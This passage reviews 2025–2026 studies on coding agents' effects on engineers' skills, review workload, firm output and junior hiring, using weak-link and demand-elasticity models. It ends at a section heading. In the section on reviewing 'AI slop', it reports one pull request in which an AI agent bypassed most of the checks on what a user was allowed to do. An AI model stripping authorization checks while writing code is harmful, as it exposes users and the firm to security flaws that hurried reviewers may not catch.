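In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic ran an experiment with 52 engineers, most of them junior. The engineers completed programming tasks with a Python library they had never used. A random half could use an AI assistant during the tasks, and everyone then took a quiz without it. The AI group scored 50% on average, and the others 67%. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill an engineer needs to catch an agent's mistakes. The AI group finished the tasks only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

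How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Some had it write the code and then figured out for themselves how it worked, while others asked for explanations along with the code. ITPro reports that both groups took longer but understood more. But they chose these methods themselves, and people who ask for explanations may learn well anyway.

The experiment measured learning over about an hour, with a chat assistant less capable than a coding agent, so it doesn't show that engineers who use AI for three years end up worse than those who don't. An engineer may also reasonably choose not to learn a library that the agent can already use. Anthropic's data on Claude Code suggest that understanding the problem matters more than being able to program. Losing the ability to debug is more serious than not knowing a library, since an engineer who can't find a fault has to trust the agent or ask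 a colleague.

Bastos and Ribeiro (2026) interviewed 13 interns and junior developers in Brazil for *Verification-Conditioned Use*. The interviewees most often decided whether to use AI based on whether they could check the result. The deadline and the difficulty of the task mattered less. One said, "I only use AI for things I already know how to do."

That rule is sensible, but it conflicts with using AI tools to narrow the gap between weaker and stronger engineers. The tools can make up for missing skills only when engineers use them for work they don't know how to do, and engineers are least able to check the results of that work. Engineers who follow the rule produce less now but keep learning, while those who ignore it produce more but leave errors for someone else to find.

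Bastos and Ribeiro describe a related trap, which they call the formative paradox: using AI leads to shallow learning, which makes it harder to develop the critical judgement that their participants say employers now want. They recruited participants mostly through personal contacts and relied solely on self-reports, which may be too favourable because participants tended to deny depending on AI themselves.

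Stronger engineers are susceptible too. *I'm Not Reading All of That* (Catalan, Dizon and colleagues, 2026), a small study of engineers using coding agents, found that their mental engagement declined as a task went on. Desikan recounts that, after seven or eight weeks, a team of students taught by the researcher Margaret-Anne Storey could no longer make simple changes without breaking something, and none of them could explain the team's design decisions.

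Relying on an agent without trying to understand its work probably keeps many weak engineers weak, though none of these studies followed people for long enough to prove it. The same tool can also explain code at any hour, as many times as needed, which few senior colleagues will do. But learning this way takes time. If a manager rewards the number of changes an engineer submits, time spent learning counts against the engineer now, and some of the benefit may go to a future employer.

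### Why a larger gain may not protect a job

Suppose agents do turn out to help weaker engineers most. Their jobs could still become less secure.

In a hypothetical example, a weaker engineer who costs $130,000 a year finishes four features a month without an agent, and a stronger one who costs $250,000 finishes ten. The features are equally good, and the example leaves out the cost of review and tokens.

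| | Weaker engineer | Stronger engineer |
|---|---|---|
| No agent | 4 a month, at $2,708 each | 10 a month, at $2,083 each |
| Agent mostly levels | 12 a month, at $903 each | 14 a month, at $1,488 each |
| Agent mostly amplifies | 6 a month, at $1,806 each | 25 a month, at $833 each |

If the agent mostly amplifies existing skill, the weaker engineer's output rises by half, but each of their features now costs the firm more than twice as much as one of the stronger engineer's. Becoming more productive hasn't helped the weaker engineer, because the stronger engineer has gained far more.

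If the agent mostly narrows the gap between engineers, the weaker engineer's output triples and the stronger engineer's rises by only 40%. The weaker engineer then costs less per feature, so a firm choosing between them at their current pay might dismiss the stronger one. A narrower gap therefore threatens stronger engineers too, or at least their extra pay.

The weaker engineer could still lose their job. The two used to produce 14 features a month together, and the stronger one can now produce 14 alone. Unless the firm wants more software than before, it has work for only one of them. But it may well want more now that features are cheaper to produce, and then both could stay.

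Levelling also makes the engineers who stay easier to replace. Suppose a new hire once needed six months to become useful, so the firm lost 24 features when the weaker engineer resigned. With an agent, a new hire needs two weeks, and the firm loses six features. The engineer produces three times as much as before, but the loss from their resignation has fallen by three quarters, so they have less power to ask for a raise. This only happens if the agent supplies most of what the engineer knew. If newcomers still need six months to learn how the billing system works, the loss rises to 72 features and the engineer has more bargaining power than before.

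There is some evidence that the engineers who benefit most from AI tools do not have the most secure jobs. Junior staff benefited most from Copilot in Microsoft's experiment, but Raymond and Dillon found that firms adopting Copilot cut hiring, mainly of juniors. The studies cover different firms and years, and neither measured how skilled the juniors were.

Engineers may also face competition from people outside the profession. Anthropic found verified success in 34% of code-producing Claude Code sessions by people in software-related occupations and 29% of those by everyone else. Managers did slightly better than the software group. This doesn't make engineers and non-engineers interchangeable, because an accountant writing a script for their own team probably has an easier task than an engineer changing a billing system. Still, the small gap is a concern for engineers whose only advantage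 was being able to write code.

In a newspaper interview that Desikan cites, a junior engineer at a large San Francisco technology company described being "basically a proxy to Claude Code", passing a manager's instructions on to the agent, and grieving that a skill that had taken years to build was now available to anyone. The agent had probably raised the engineer's output a good deal, but the manager could now type the instructions in directly.

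## Why more code has not brought as much more finished software

When an engineer triples their output with an agent, or a manager prompts one directly, the firm gets more code but may not get much more software that customers can use. People still have to decide what to build, review the changes, fit them into the rest of the program and release them. If those people work no faster than before, they will either leave most of the extra code waiting or approve it with little scrutiny.

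### The weak-link model

Economists call steps like these weak links, because the worst or slowest one limits the whole chain. In 1993 Michael Kremer named a theory of this kind after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger along with thousands of parts that worked. In 2011 Charles Jones applied similar reasoning to whole economies, where unreliable electricity can hold back a factory however good its machines are. A production function, which relates inputs to output, makes the idea precise:

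*Y = (aX^r + (1 − a)H^r)^(1/r)*

Here Y is finished software, X is AI-assisted code, and H is the human effort that comes after the code, such as review, testing and release. The weight a, between 0 and 1, sets how much the code matters. r sets the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r), which measures how easily one input can replace the other. If the elasticity is high, a firm with too few reviewers can compensate by writing more code. If it is close to zero, the firm needs code and review in nearly fixed proportions, as a bicycle maker needs frames and wheels, and more code without more review adds almost nothing.

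Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 for software, which makes r equal to −3. Suppose the two inputs have equal weight (an invented figure) and both start at 1, so that output is also 1. Then raise the code to 2.8 and leave the human effort alone:

*Y = (0.5 × 2.8^−3 + 0.5 × 1^−3)^(−1/3) ≈ (0.023 + 0.5)^(−1/3) ≈ 1.24*

Code has risen by 180% and output by 24%. Because r is negative, extra code raises output by shrinking the first term of the formula, which has already fallen to 0.023. Unlimited code would reduce that term to zero, and output would then be 0.5^(−1/3), or 1.26, times its starting level, a rise of 26%.

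| Code (X) | Human effort after the code (H) | Finished software (Y) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.21 |
| 2.8 | 1 | 1.24 |
| 10 | 1 | 1.26 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.26 |
| 2.8 | 1.5 | 1.80 |
| 2.8 | 2 | 2.27 |

Once the firm has 2.8 times the code, 10% more code raises its output by less than half a percent, while 10% more reviewing and testing raises it by more than 9%.

The 26% ceiling is only as reliable as the elasticity of 0.25 behind it. With the same weights, output could at most double at an elasticity of 0.5 and reach eight times its old level at 0.75, and at 1 or above there is no ceiling. Demirer and colleagues fitted their figure to data on autocomplete from 2022, because autocomplete helps at only one stage and its effect is therefore easier to trace through the others. They assumed that every stage has the same elasticity and weight, and they describe the model as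 highly stylised. Their best-fitting weight on the previous stage's output was 0.75, which raises the ceiling at a single stage to 59%. But code passes through five such stages before release, and the increase shrinks at each one. With these values, unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9%.

The example also holds H fixed, but an engineer can change it. Suppose an engineer used to spend half of a 40-hour week writing code and half on everything after it, and an agent makes the writing ten times faster. If they keep the same split, they produce ten times as much code and 26% more finished software. If they instead spend about 6 hours writing and 34 hours checking, testing and releasing, they produce three times as much code as before and twice as much finished software.

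METR's *Uplift is insensitive to σ, assuming ~8× code output* allows for the same kind of shift among researchers who produce eight times as much code. It estimates their overall gain at about 2.8 times, almost regardless of σ, the elasticity of substitution between code and other work. If the two can't easily replace each other, researchers will have moved hours away from coding, so each remaining hour of coding must have sped up by more than eight times. That larger speedup roughly offsets the tighter bottleneck from other work.

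One person can change how they spend their time much more easily than a firm can, especially when the reviewer is busy and on another team. An engineer who only prompts doesn't make this change and spends the hours saved on more prompts.

### From lines of code to releases

Demirer and colleagues looked for weak links in their data on GitHub developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been about as active, and had also opened a pull request, on the same date a year earlier. They then followed each pair for 30 weeks, comparing each developer's weekly output with their own average before adoption. Directly comparing adopters with non-adopters would have been misleading, because developers tend to try a new tool at the start of a busy spell and some apparent non-adopters were probably using AI in private.

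To check that it wasn't just measuring busy spells, the study made the same comparison for two tools without AI. Commits jumped after developers subscribed to GitHub Pro, a paid account, but the effect didn't last. After developers adopted Docker, which packages software and may itself save time, the increase in commits settled at 23%. For interactive agents, the increase settled at 109%, which is too much for busy spells to explain.

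The table gives the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The last column adds the three generations of tools together.

| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | +1,630% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | +290% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | +150% |
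| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not estimated | +30% |

Agents tend to write more lines of code than a person would for the same job, so the top row overstates how much they add. This explains some of the drop, but not why commits rose six times as much as releases. If AI leads people to split their work into smaller commits, the commit figure would be too high, but the average commit did not get shorter.

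The 30% for releases is the most important number in the table but also the least reliable. It covers only the minority of developers who had released something in the weeks before adoption. Autonomous agents can't publish a release themselves, so the figure leaves out anything they contributed to one. The 20% for interactive agents combines 29% for Claude Code with close to zero for Codex and GitHub's own interactive agent. A team that releases monthly will make twelve releases a year however much it puts into each, so the count could miss a real increase in finished software.

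The number of new iPhone apps released each month rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 to about 100,000 by April 2026. New Chrome extensions more than doubled from their 2023 level, and new apps on Google Play recovered modestly after a long decline. Yet total use of each month's new apps in their first three months was flat or falling in all three stores. On Apple's store, where Demirer and colleagues measured use by counting ratings, the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86% during 2025.

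Either the additional apps are worse or people have no more time to try new apps than before, and the data can't distinguish the two. In the second case, customers' attention limits how much new software gets used, and a firm can't fix that by hiring reviewers. But the app data cover barely a year of coding agents, and a good app may need more than three months to attract users.

The study covers only public projects. Using GitHub's internal data for November 2025, Demirer and colleagues found that their method identified 24% of the people using GitHub's autonomous agent, although it captured 73% of those people's use. Most engineers worried about redundancy work on private code, where a company decides who reviews what and pays them to do it, so the bottleneck could be more or less severe there.

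Another figure probably overstates the gap between code and value. Osmani, in *Agentic Code Review*, cites data from the analytics company GitClear showing that daily AI users produce about four times as much as non-users, but only about 12% more than they themselves did a year earlier. Osmani interprets this as four times the code for a tenth more value. But the fourfold difference is between different groups of people, and many of the heavy users may have been producing far more than their colleagues all along. The 12% increase is a better measure of AI's effect, though even that may be too high because stronger developers were more likely to be in the AI group.

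### What changed inside firms

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied software work inside 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. They used records of about 300 million events from Jellyfish, which sells software for analysing engineering teams. The events include code changes on GitHub, tasks in the project tracker Jira and meetings in Google Calendar, so they could follow work from the first line of code until it went live.

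Firms adopted AI at different times, partly because security and legal approval take longer at some than at others. Chen and Stratton compared firms that had adopted AI with firms that adopted it later or had not done so by the end of the study, assuming that all of them would have followed similar paths without AI. This assumption is plausible but not certain, because a firm that approves new tools quickly may also be better at other things.

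After firms adopted AI assistants, the earlier generation of tools, lines of code rose by 12%, commits by 9% and pull requests by 5%, but only the rise in commits was statistically significant. After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%, all statistically significant. These increases are much smaller than those on GitHub, at least partly because they are averages over everyone at the firm, including engineers who didn't use the new tool.

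Chen and Stratton then counted resolved issues, which are tasks whose code has gone live, and resolved epics, which are whole features or projects. Both counts rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but the increases were not statistically significant. A count of issues would miss any improvement that came from engineers taking on larger tasks, so they also predicted how long each issue would take an engineer to resolve. The average predicted time did not change.

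The study found no significant increase in output, but its estimates for agents rule out only a rise of more than 12%, so resolved issues could have gone up by 10% without the study detecting it. In that case, more than two fifths of the increase in pull requests would have turned into finished work. That would still be a disappointing gain from 30% more code, but a firm might be happy to pay for it.

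Code review seems to account for much of the difference. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Jellyfish, writing about an earlier version of the study, suggests that engineers may also have used the time they saved to test more or tidy up old code, and that cautious firms may have given AI mostly low-risk maintenance. Better testing should eventually help customers even if it closes no extra tickets this quarter, so issue counts may understate the benefit of AI.

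Employment barely moved. For agents, Chen and Stratton rule out an average fall of more than 2.9% in firms' total headcount and of more than 13.8% in the number of engineers. The second bound is loose, since an average loss of ten engineers per 100 might have gone undetected. Headcount also changes slowly, and studies of hiring have found larger effects.

Still, if the same engineers produce 30% more code but hardly any more finished software, the firm can't finish as much software with 30% fewer of them. It may want different people, though. In the weak-link model, the firm has plenty of code but too little capacity for the steps that follow, so an engineer who can only add code is the easiest to do without.

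### What unchecked code costs a team

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that aimed to double merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer's load had doubled.

The number of changes the median reviewer approved without comment each month roughly doubled, but the number they commented on stayed at about three, so reviewers weren't doing twice as much careful reading. The share of pull requests that received any written comment in a human review fell from 39% to 21%.

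Code from AI also took longer to review. He and colleagues compared pull requests that the company had labelled as AI-authored with other pull requests of similar size by the same person in the same month. The AI-authored ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first human review to merge, but they did not go through more rounds of revision. Chen and Stratton also found that reviewing AI's code took longer, but in their study more changes needed revising.

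When the review queue is full, unchecked code can easily make an engineer's marginal contribution negative. In a hypothetical team, reviewers have 60 hours a month, and careful engineers always have more changes waiting than the reviewers can read. Each careful change takes an hour to review, and all are merged. An engineer who only prompts submits 20 changes a month. Each takes an hour and a half to review because the reviewer has to work out what it is for, 40% need another hour of review after being sent back, and the team abandons 20%.

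| | Review hours on unchecked changes | Unchecked changes merged | Careful changes merged | Total merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the prompting-only engineer | 0 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| With the prompting-only engineer | 38 | 16 | 22 | 38 |

The engineer merges 16 changes a month and looks busy, but the team merges 22 fewer than it would without this engineer. The team could limit the loss by putting this engineer's changes at the back of the queue, but someone would first have to notice whose changes were causing it.

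A tired reviewer may well approve the change after a glance. This saves the hour and a half and does no harm if the code is good. If the code is bad, someone later has to work out why the customer who paused on 31 January was never charged again.

Reviewers have often complained about the burden of checking "AI slop", low-quality AI-generated work that looks competent and takes far less effort to make than to assess. In *An Endless Stream of AI Slop*, Baltes, Cheong and Treude (2026) analysed 1,154 posts from the discussion sites Reddit and Hacker News, which they found by searching for "ai slop". Most of the writers were presumably already annoyed, so the study can't show how common the problem is. It is more useful for understanding how the burden reaches reviewers.

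One team described getting 30 pull requests a day for six reviewers, or five each. If each review took an hour and a half, reviewing would fill the whole working day. One reviewer felt like "the first human being to ever lay eyes on this code". Another asked the people who had submitted a change whether they knew what their code did, and they didn't. In one pull request, the AI had bypassed most of the checks on what a user was allowed to do, the kind of fault that gets through when a reviewer approves a change without comment.

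Some reviewers said they had become unpaid prompt engineers, because the code's author pasted their comments into the agent and sent back whatever it produced. The reviewers could have prompted the agent themselves in less time.

Baltes and colleagues call this a tragedy of the commons, in which individuals gain by using up something that everyone shares. Here, code authors get credit for speed by using up reviewers' time. Most of the remedies that developers proposed move some of the work back to the author. Some teams refuse to review changes of more than 500 lines, require authors to review their own code first, or have them walk a colleague through it in person. A live walkthrough seems particularly hard for engineers who only prompt, because they would have to understand the change beforehand.

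### Whether better models and automated review remove the bottleneck

All of this could be temporary. Review takes up people's time because people do it, and AI can review code too.

The bottleneck has already moved once. Demirer and colleagues used their autocomplete figures to predict what interactive agents would achieve if they also helped only with writing lines of code. Their predictions for files, commits and pull requests were about two thirds too low, so the agents must have helped at later stages as well. Autonomous agents raised pull requests by 72% but commits by only 34%, presumably because they open pull requests themselves. When a tool works closer to release, its output has fewer human stages left to pass through, so a modest improvement in reviewing could be worth more than a large improvement in writing code.

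Newer models may also need less supervision. Among the earliest adopters of Claude Code, the effect on commits was fairly stable through the summer of 2025, then rose sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November. Demirer and colleagues attribute the rise mainly to the better model, and less to practice. In a study of one company, He and colleagues found no clear extra gain for AI users over non-users after the same release, but the comparison is imprecise because few developers there still worked without AI. Both studies end in spring 2026 or earlier, and several stronger models have come out since.

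Automated review has spread quickly. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share with any human review fell from 89% to 68%. Late in the study, the company began approving some changes without human review. According to Osmani, GitHub reports that its review tool has done more than 60 million reviews, a tenfold increase in less than a year, and that an agent takes part in more than one in five reviews on the platform.

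Surprisingly, nothing obvious broke. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly at the company, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is the best evidence so far that a firm can hand much of its reviewing to machines. It also raises the possibility that some of the human reviewing had never caught much.

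But these checks are fairly crude. They would catch a change so bad that someone soon reversed it, but miss a gradual loss of revenue, an undiscovered security hole, or code that will take twice as long to change next year. He et al. conclude only that quality didn't suddenly collapse. The gains were also concentrated in newer projects. Adopting AI raised a developer's pull requests by 44% in projects begun since 2022, and by a statistically insignificant 12% in older ones. The newer projects used more modern technology, which may explain part of the gap, but old systems are also where reviewers most need unwritten knowledge.

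If automated review works, it acts in the model like an increase in H. With 2.8 times the code, doubling the effective amount of review, testing and release work would raise output from 24% to 127% above its old level. Automating review alone would achieve less, because testing, release and the choice of what to build would still need people. Judging by the app stores, customers also may not want all of the extra software.

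Automated review would both help and hurt the prompting-only engineer. In the hypothetical team, it could clear the review queue, and the engineer's 16 merged changes a month would then add to the team's output instead of displacing 38 careful ones. But if one agent can write a change and another can check it, the firm could get those 16 from anyone who has time to prompt.

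## How AI has changed the hiring and employment of engineers

If anyone with time to prompt can produce a finished change, a firm might need fewer engineers for the same amount of work. But it may also sell more software once each change costs less, in which case it could need as many engineers as before, or more.

### When cheaper software creates jobs

Suppose each engineer comes to produce A times as much finished software for the same pay, and that engineers' pay is the only cost of making it. Each unit of software then costs 1/A of what it did. If competition forces firms to pass the whole saving on to customers, the price falls to 1/A too. The price elasticity of demand, e, measures how strongly customers respond to a lower price, and here they buy A^e times as much. Since each engineer now produces A times as much, employment changes by a factor of A^e divided by A:

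*New employment ÷ old employment = A^(e − 1)*

The table uses A = 1.3, which is roughly the estimated rise in releases per developer on GitHub from all three generations of tools.

| Price elasticity (e) | Software sold, if firms pass on the whole saving | Engineers employed, if firms pass on the whole saving | Engineers employed, if firms pass on half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +14% | −12% | −18% |
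| 1 | +30% | No change | −13% |
| 1.5 | +48% | +14% | −8% |

The last column also applies if the industry passes on the whole saving but engineers' pay is only half the cost of software, because the price falls by the same amount. In either case, the number of jobs grows only if the elasticity is above about 2.1, meaning that people buy a great deal more software when it gets cheaper.

In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, a June 2026 essay in AI as Normal Technology, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that the United States went from almost no programmers in 1950 to millions today, even though programming tools kept improving. This history is encouraging, but computers also became far cheaper over the same period, which would have raised demand for software even if programmers had become no more productive. The recent flood of phone apps also hasn't led people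 to use new apps more. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that apps compete for people's limited attention, whereas companies still do many things by hand that software could do.

A single firm can also take customers from its rivals by cutting prices, so it faces more elastic demand than the whole industry does. Early adopters of AI could therefore hire more engineers while the total number of engineering jobs falls.

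### Why a larger total can leave some engineers out

The United States had about 500,000 computer programmers in 1995. By 2025 it had 250,000 programmers and 2.25 million software developers, according to DeLong in *Coding Agents as a Continuation of the Normal Technological Development*. Narayanan and Kapoor explain that, in the official statistics, programmers mostly implement other people's designs, while developers do more of the work before and after the coding. Programmers also earn much less than developers. Some of the change may only be in job titles, but someone who could only turn a specification into code would have had fewer jobs to apply for, even though the profession had grown fivefold.

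Raymond and Dillon express this as an accounting identity. The number of people a firm needs in one kind of job equals its total software work, times the share it gives to that job, divided by how much each person gets done. Cheaper software raises the total for every kind of job, but the firm can change the shares at the same time.

Suppose a firm has 100 engineers, 40 of them junior. If the elasticity is 1.5 and the firm passes on the whole saving, it grows to 114 engineers. If it also cuts the juniors' share of the work from 40% to 20%, it will employ 91 experienced engineers, up from 60, and 23 juniors, down from 40.

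### What happened at firms that adopted Copilot

Raymond and Dillon's study is the best evidence so far that an AI coding tool changed whom firms hire. It covers 5,414 multinational firms from January 2021 to June 2025. Together they employ 38% of US programmers, and all of them stored their code on GitHub before GitHub began selling Copilot to large organisations in January 2023.

Raymond and Dillon compared firms by the dates of their GitHub contract reviews rather than by whether they bought Copilot, because the buyers were larger and had been hiring faster. At a large firm, the lawyers, security staff and purchasing department all have to approve a new tool, and they already meet for the scheduled review of the firm's GitHub contract. GitHub and its customers had set these dates before Copilot went on sale to them, so whether a firm's review fell in March or October 2023 should have had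 little to do with its hiring plans.

A year after their review, firms were about 19 percentage points more likely to have adopted Copilot than firms still waiting for theirs, and their monthly technical hiring was 7.6% lower. If Copilot caused the whole difference, the fall came from the minority of firms that adopted it because of the review, so hiring at those firms must have fallen by much more than 7.6%. On this assumption, the study estimates that their quarterly technical hiring fell by 29%, from about 55 hires to 39.

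The 7.6% is barely statistically significant. The 29% is much less certain because it combines the uncertainty about hiring with the uncertainty about adoption. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 61% to a rise of 9%.

Several checks support the view that Copilot caused the drop in technical hiring. Earlier contract reviews, held before Copilot was on sale, had no effect on technical hiring. Firms didn't hire fewer accountants after the 2023 reviews, as they probably would have in a general hiring freeze. They also had 14% fewer technical vacancies, which took no longer to fill, so the firms seem to have wanted fewer people, not just had trouble finding them.

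The fall in hiring was concentrated in junior jobs that consisted largely of coding. A role's coding share and seniority predicted the fall only in combination. Writing, testing, explaining and fixing code made up an estimated 47% of software engineers' work and 7% of systems engineers'. Firms that adopted Copilot because of the review hired about 40% fewer junior software engineers. Before Copilot, 72% of junior technical hires went into the four roles with the most coding, and the estimates imply that adoption cut that share to 52%.

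Raymond and Dillon suggest one reason is that junior jobs consist more of separate coding tasks, which are easy to specify, hand over and check. An experienced engineer's coding is harder to separate from design, knowledge of the business and coordination with other teams. Experienced engineers may also have used Copilot for work they would once have given to a junior.

The study's central estimate is a fall of about 15% in the hiring of experienced software engineers, but it could not distinguish this from no change. The experienced engineers whom firms hired after a review had on average 1.3 more years since their first degree, and were 4.7 percentage points more likely to have a postgraduate degree. These averages cover all reviewed firms. If the firms that adopted because of the review accounted for the whole change, their new hires would have had more than six extra years since their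 first degree, which is hard to believe, so the direction of the change is more credible than its size.

Firms also filled about 13% fewer experienced software engineering posts with outside hires, but no fewer with existing employees. Engineers who already knew the firm's systems seem to have had an advantage over equally experienced outsiders.

Separations did not rise detectably, and the estimates rule out an increase of more than about 12%. That is probably the study's most reassuring number for an engineer worried about redundancy, but the data end in June 2025, before agents spread through large firms. Anthropic launched its business version of Claude Code that August, and Cursor followed in October. Raymond and Dillon warn that agents could replace more junior work and some senior work. They also say that firms may have cut hiring because they expected too much of AI, in which case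 some of the jobs could come back.

### Payroll records up to 2026

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses more recent data from ADP, a payroll company, covering between 3.5 and 5 million US employees a month up to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by AI exposure, an estimate of how many of an occupation's tasks a language model could help with.

Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three groups. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three groups, compared with 15% lower in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the most exposed occupations grew by about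 4%.

As with Copilot, the gap comes from hiring. People leave this age group every year by turning 26, so it shrinks if firms stop replacing them, even if they dismiss no one. Young workers in the most exposed jobs were not leaving their employers at a higher rate than before. Both hiring and separations have fallen across the economy, which favors people who already have a job over those looking for their first.

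The headline figure covers many occupations besides engineering, and it hardly changes when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out computer jobs. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries Dashboard* updates the payroll figures monthly and shows software developers separately. In July 2026 it showed that employment since ChatGPT's release had fallen substantially for developers aged 22 to 25, fallen modestly for the next-youngest group, and grown for older developers.

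Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they haven't shown that AI caused any of this. For young workers, they find a gap of 18 percentage points between the most and least exposed occupations. The gap falls to 9 points when they adjust for the share of people in each occupation who have degrees, and to a statistically insignificant 8 when they also adjust for interest rates and remote work. AI is good at the kind of knowledge universities teach, so adjusting for education may remove part of AI's effect. It may also remove the effect of something else that hurt graduates, such as lost schooling during the pandemic, and the data aren't enough to tell which.

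From 2022 to 2024, the gap was also much larger in ADP's payroll records than in a national survey, at 13 points against 2. The survey's figure could easily be due to chance. In professional, information and financial services, however, the two sources nearly agree, at 23 and 21 points. Many software engineers work in those industries, so the payroll figures may reflect their prospects better than those of the whole economy.

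### Who is hiring engineers now

Engineers made up 55% of hiring at the largest technology companies, up from 46% in 2019, according to Channel Dive's account of a 2026 report by the investment firm SignalFire. Hiring of designers had fallen by 48% and of product managers by 39%.

Engineering hiring has done well mainly in comparison with hiring for other jobs, because technology hiring overall was only 75% of its level before the pandemic. If both figures describe the same companies, they imply that about 10% fewer engineers were hired than in 2019.

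Entry-level hiring has fallen by 65% at major technology companies since 2019, and by more than 75% at young startups. Both now mostly hire people with at least ten years' experience. The period includes the pandemic boom, the slump after it and the arrival of AI, so the figures show how hard it is for new graduates to get hired but are much less useful for explaining why. Across all subjects, unemployment among new US graduates reached 5.6% in early 2026, 1.6 percentage points higher than three years before, according to SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute.

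Vacancies for engineers can rise while fewer junior engineers have jobs because, as Haldar points out, openings are a leading indicator and employment is a lagging one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI also leads employers to post more jobs that they are less serious about filling, so an engineer who sees plenty of vacancies but gets no replies may not be doing anything wrong.

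### Why the studies disagree

Other researchers have found little effect on employment, or a positive one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite three earlier studies, including one from the Budget Lab at Yale, that also found no widespread loss of jobs in exposed occupations. According to a June research note from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), Johnston and Makridis used US data up to 2024 and linked exposure to higher employment across whole sectors. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Federal Reserve economists who estimate that the number of coders is still growing, but about 3 percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. The economists define coders broadly, by their skills, and don't count people who left to work for themselves.

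Chen and Stratton's finding of no clear effect on employment is compatible with a large fall in hiring, because a firm can cut hiring sharply and take years to become noticeably smaller. The average firm in the Copilot study employed 823 technical workers and hired about 18 a month. A 7.6% fall in hiring means 16 fewer hires over a year, or 2% of the technical workforce. Raymond and Dillon estimated that technical headcount was 1.6% lower, which they couldn't distinguish from no change.

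Exposure is another source of disagreement. It measures what AI could do in an occupation, not whether an employer has bought AI tools. Studies that use it have to compare occupations, and exposed occupations differ from others in many ways besides AI. Software developers are more likely than roofers to have degrees, to work from home, and to have had a strong job market in 2021. Averaging over an occupation also hides differences within it. In the Copilot study, a role's coding share predicted nothing until Raymond and Dillon separated juniors from everyone else.

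How people use AI may matter more for employment than how much they could use it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records to separate occupations where people mostly hand whole tasks to Claude from those where they mostly work through tasks with it. Employment of young workers fell in the first group but did not fall in the same way in the second. This fits the idea that delegating tasks to AI replaces junior staff, though it is a comparison between occupations.

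Interest rates are the main rival explanation. When borrowing is cheap, companies can afford to hire engineers for projects that may not pay off for years. Technical hiring at the firms Raymond and Dillon studied began to fall in March 2022, when the Federal Reserve started raising rates, ten months before those firms could buy Copilot. In May 2025, Second Thoughts' *First, They Came for the Software Engineers…* reported a similar argument from a coding school, which said that engineers' job prospects were just as poor in industries that banned AI tools, such as finance. One school's impression is weak evidence, and such bans may well have become rarer since.

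But interest rates don't easily explain why the gap for young workers kept widening after rates had peaked and begun to fall. Adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates hardly changes the payroll results, though the sensitivity measure comes mostly from industries that make physical goods and may be a poor fit for software.

Part of the decline among young workers in exposed occupations came before ChatGPT. They had gained about 13 percentage points on the others by mid-2020 and have lost about 30 since. The first 13 points of that loss, complete by late 2022, reversed the earlier gain, and the other 17 took them below where they had started. A study that starts at the mid-2020 peak will therefore overstate AI's effect, because it counts the return to the earlier level.

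Studies that compare adopters with other firms have a different problem, because growing firms adopted AI first. Raymond and Dillon compared firms that eventually bought Copilot with firms that never did, before and after ChatGPT's release. The buyers' technical hiring fell by 10.1% relative to the others, while their technical headcount rose by 6.7%. Both numbers largely reflect the buyers' hiring spree in 2021, which made their later hiring look weak and their workforce look large. Depending on which measure they used, researchers could have concluded from the same firms that AI destroys jobs or that it creates them.

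Using the review dates avoids this problem but doesn't show how much of the slump is due to AI. Average technical hiring in the sample fell by 29% between 2022 and 2024. Raymond and Dillon attribute between 10% and 51% of that fall to Copilot, depending on how far the effect at firms that adopted it because of a review applies to other firms. Even at 51%, about half the fall would be due to other causes, such as interest rates and the correction after pandemic hiring.

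### What employment records leave out

None of these datasets records whether an engineer mostly prompts, so a careful engineer and one who only prompts can look identical in all three. Raymond and Dillon's data include each person's role and seniority, ADP's include age, job title and pay, and SignalFire's include years of experience.

So we can't infer from the fall in junior hiring how many prompting-only engineers have lost work. But if firms cut junior posts because an agent can do tasks that are easy to hand over and check, then an engineer of any age who contributes nothing beyond handing over such tasks seems at risk for the same reason. Testing this would require linking employment records to logs of how each person used the tools, which none of the studies here does.

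When recruiting, employers also struggle to tell whether a candidate checks an agent's work. Firms that adopted Copilot seem to have asked for another year of experience or a master's degree, but neither requirement shows whether a candidate does this. An experienced engineer who only prompts may meet these requirements more easily than a careful recent graduate.

Dismissals could have risen even though total separations haven't, because people resign less when few firms are hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of California unemployment claims that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among graduates in exposed jobs. Company announcements of dismissals are a poor guide to whether AI caused them.

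### Whether deciding and delivering protect engineers' jobs

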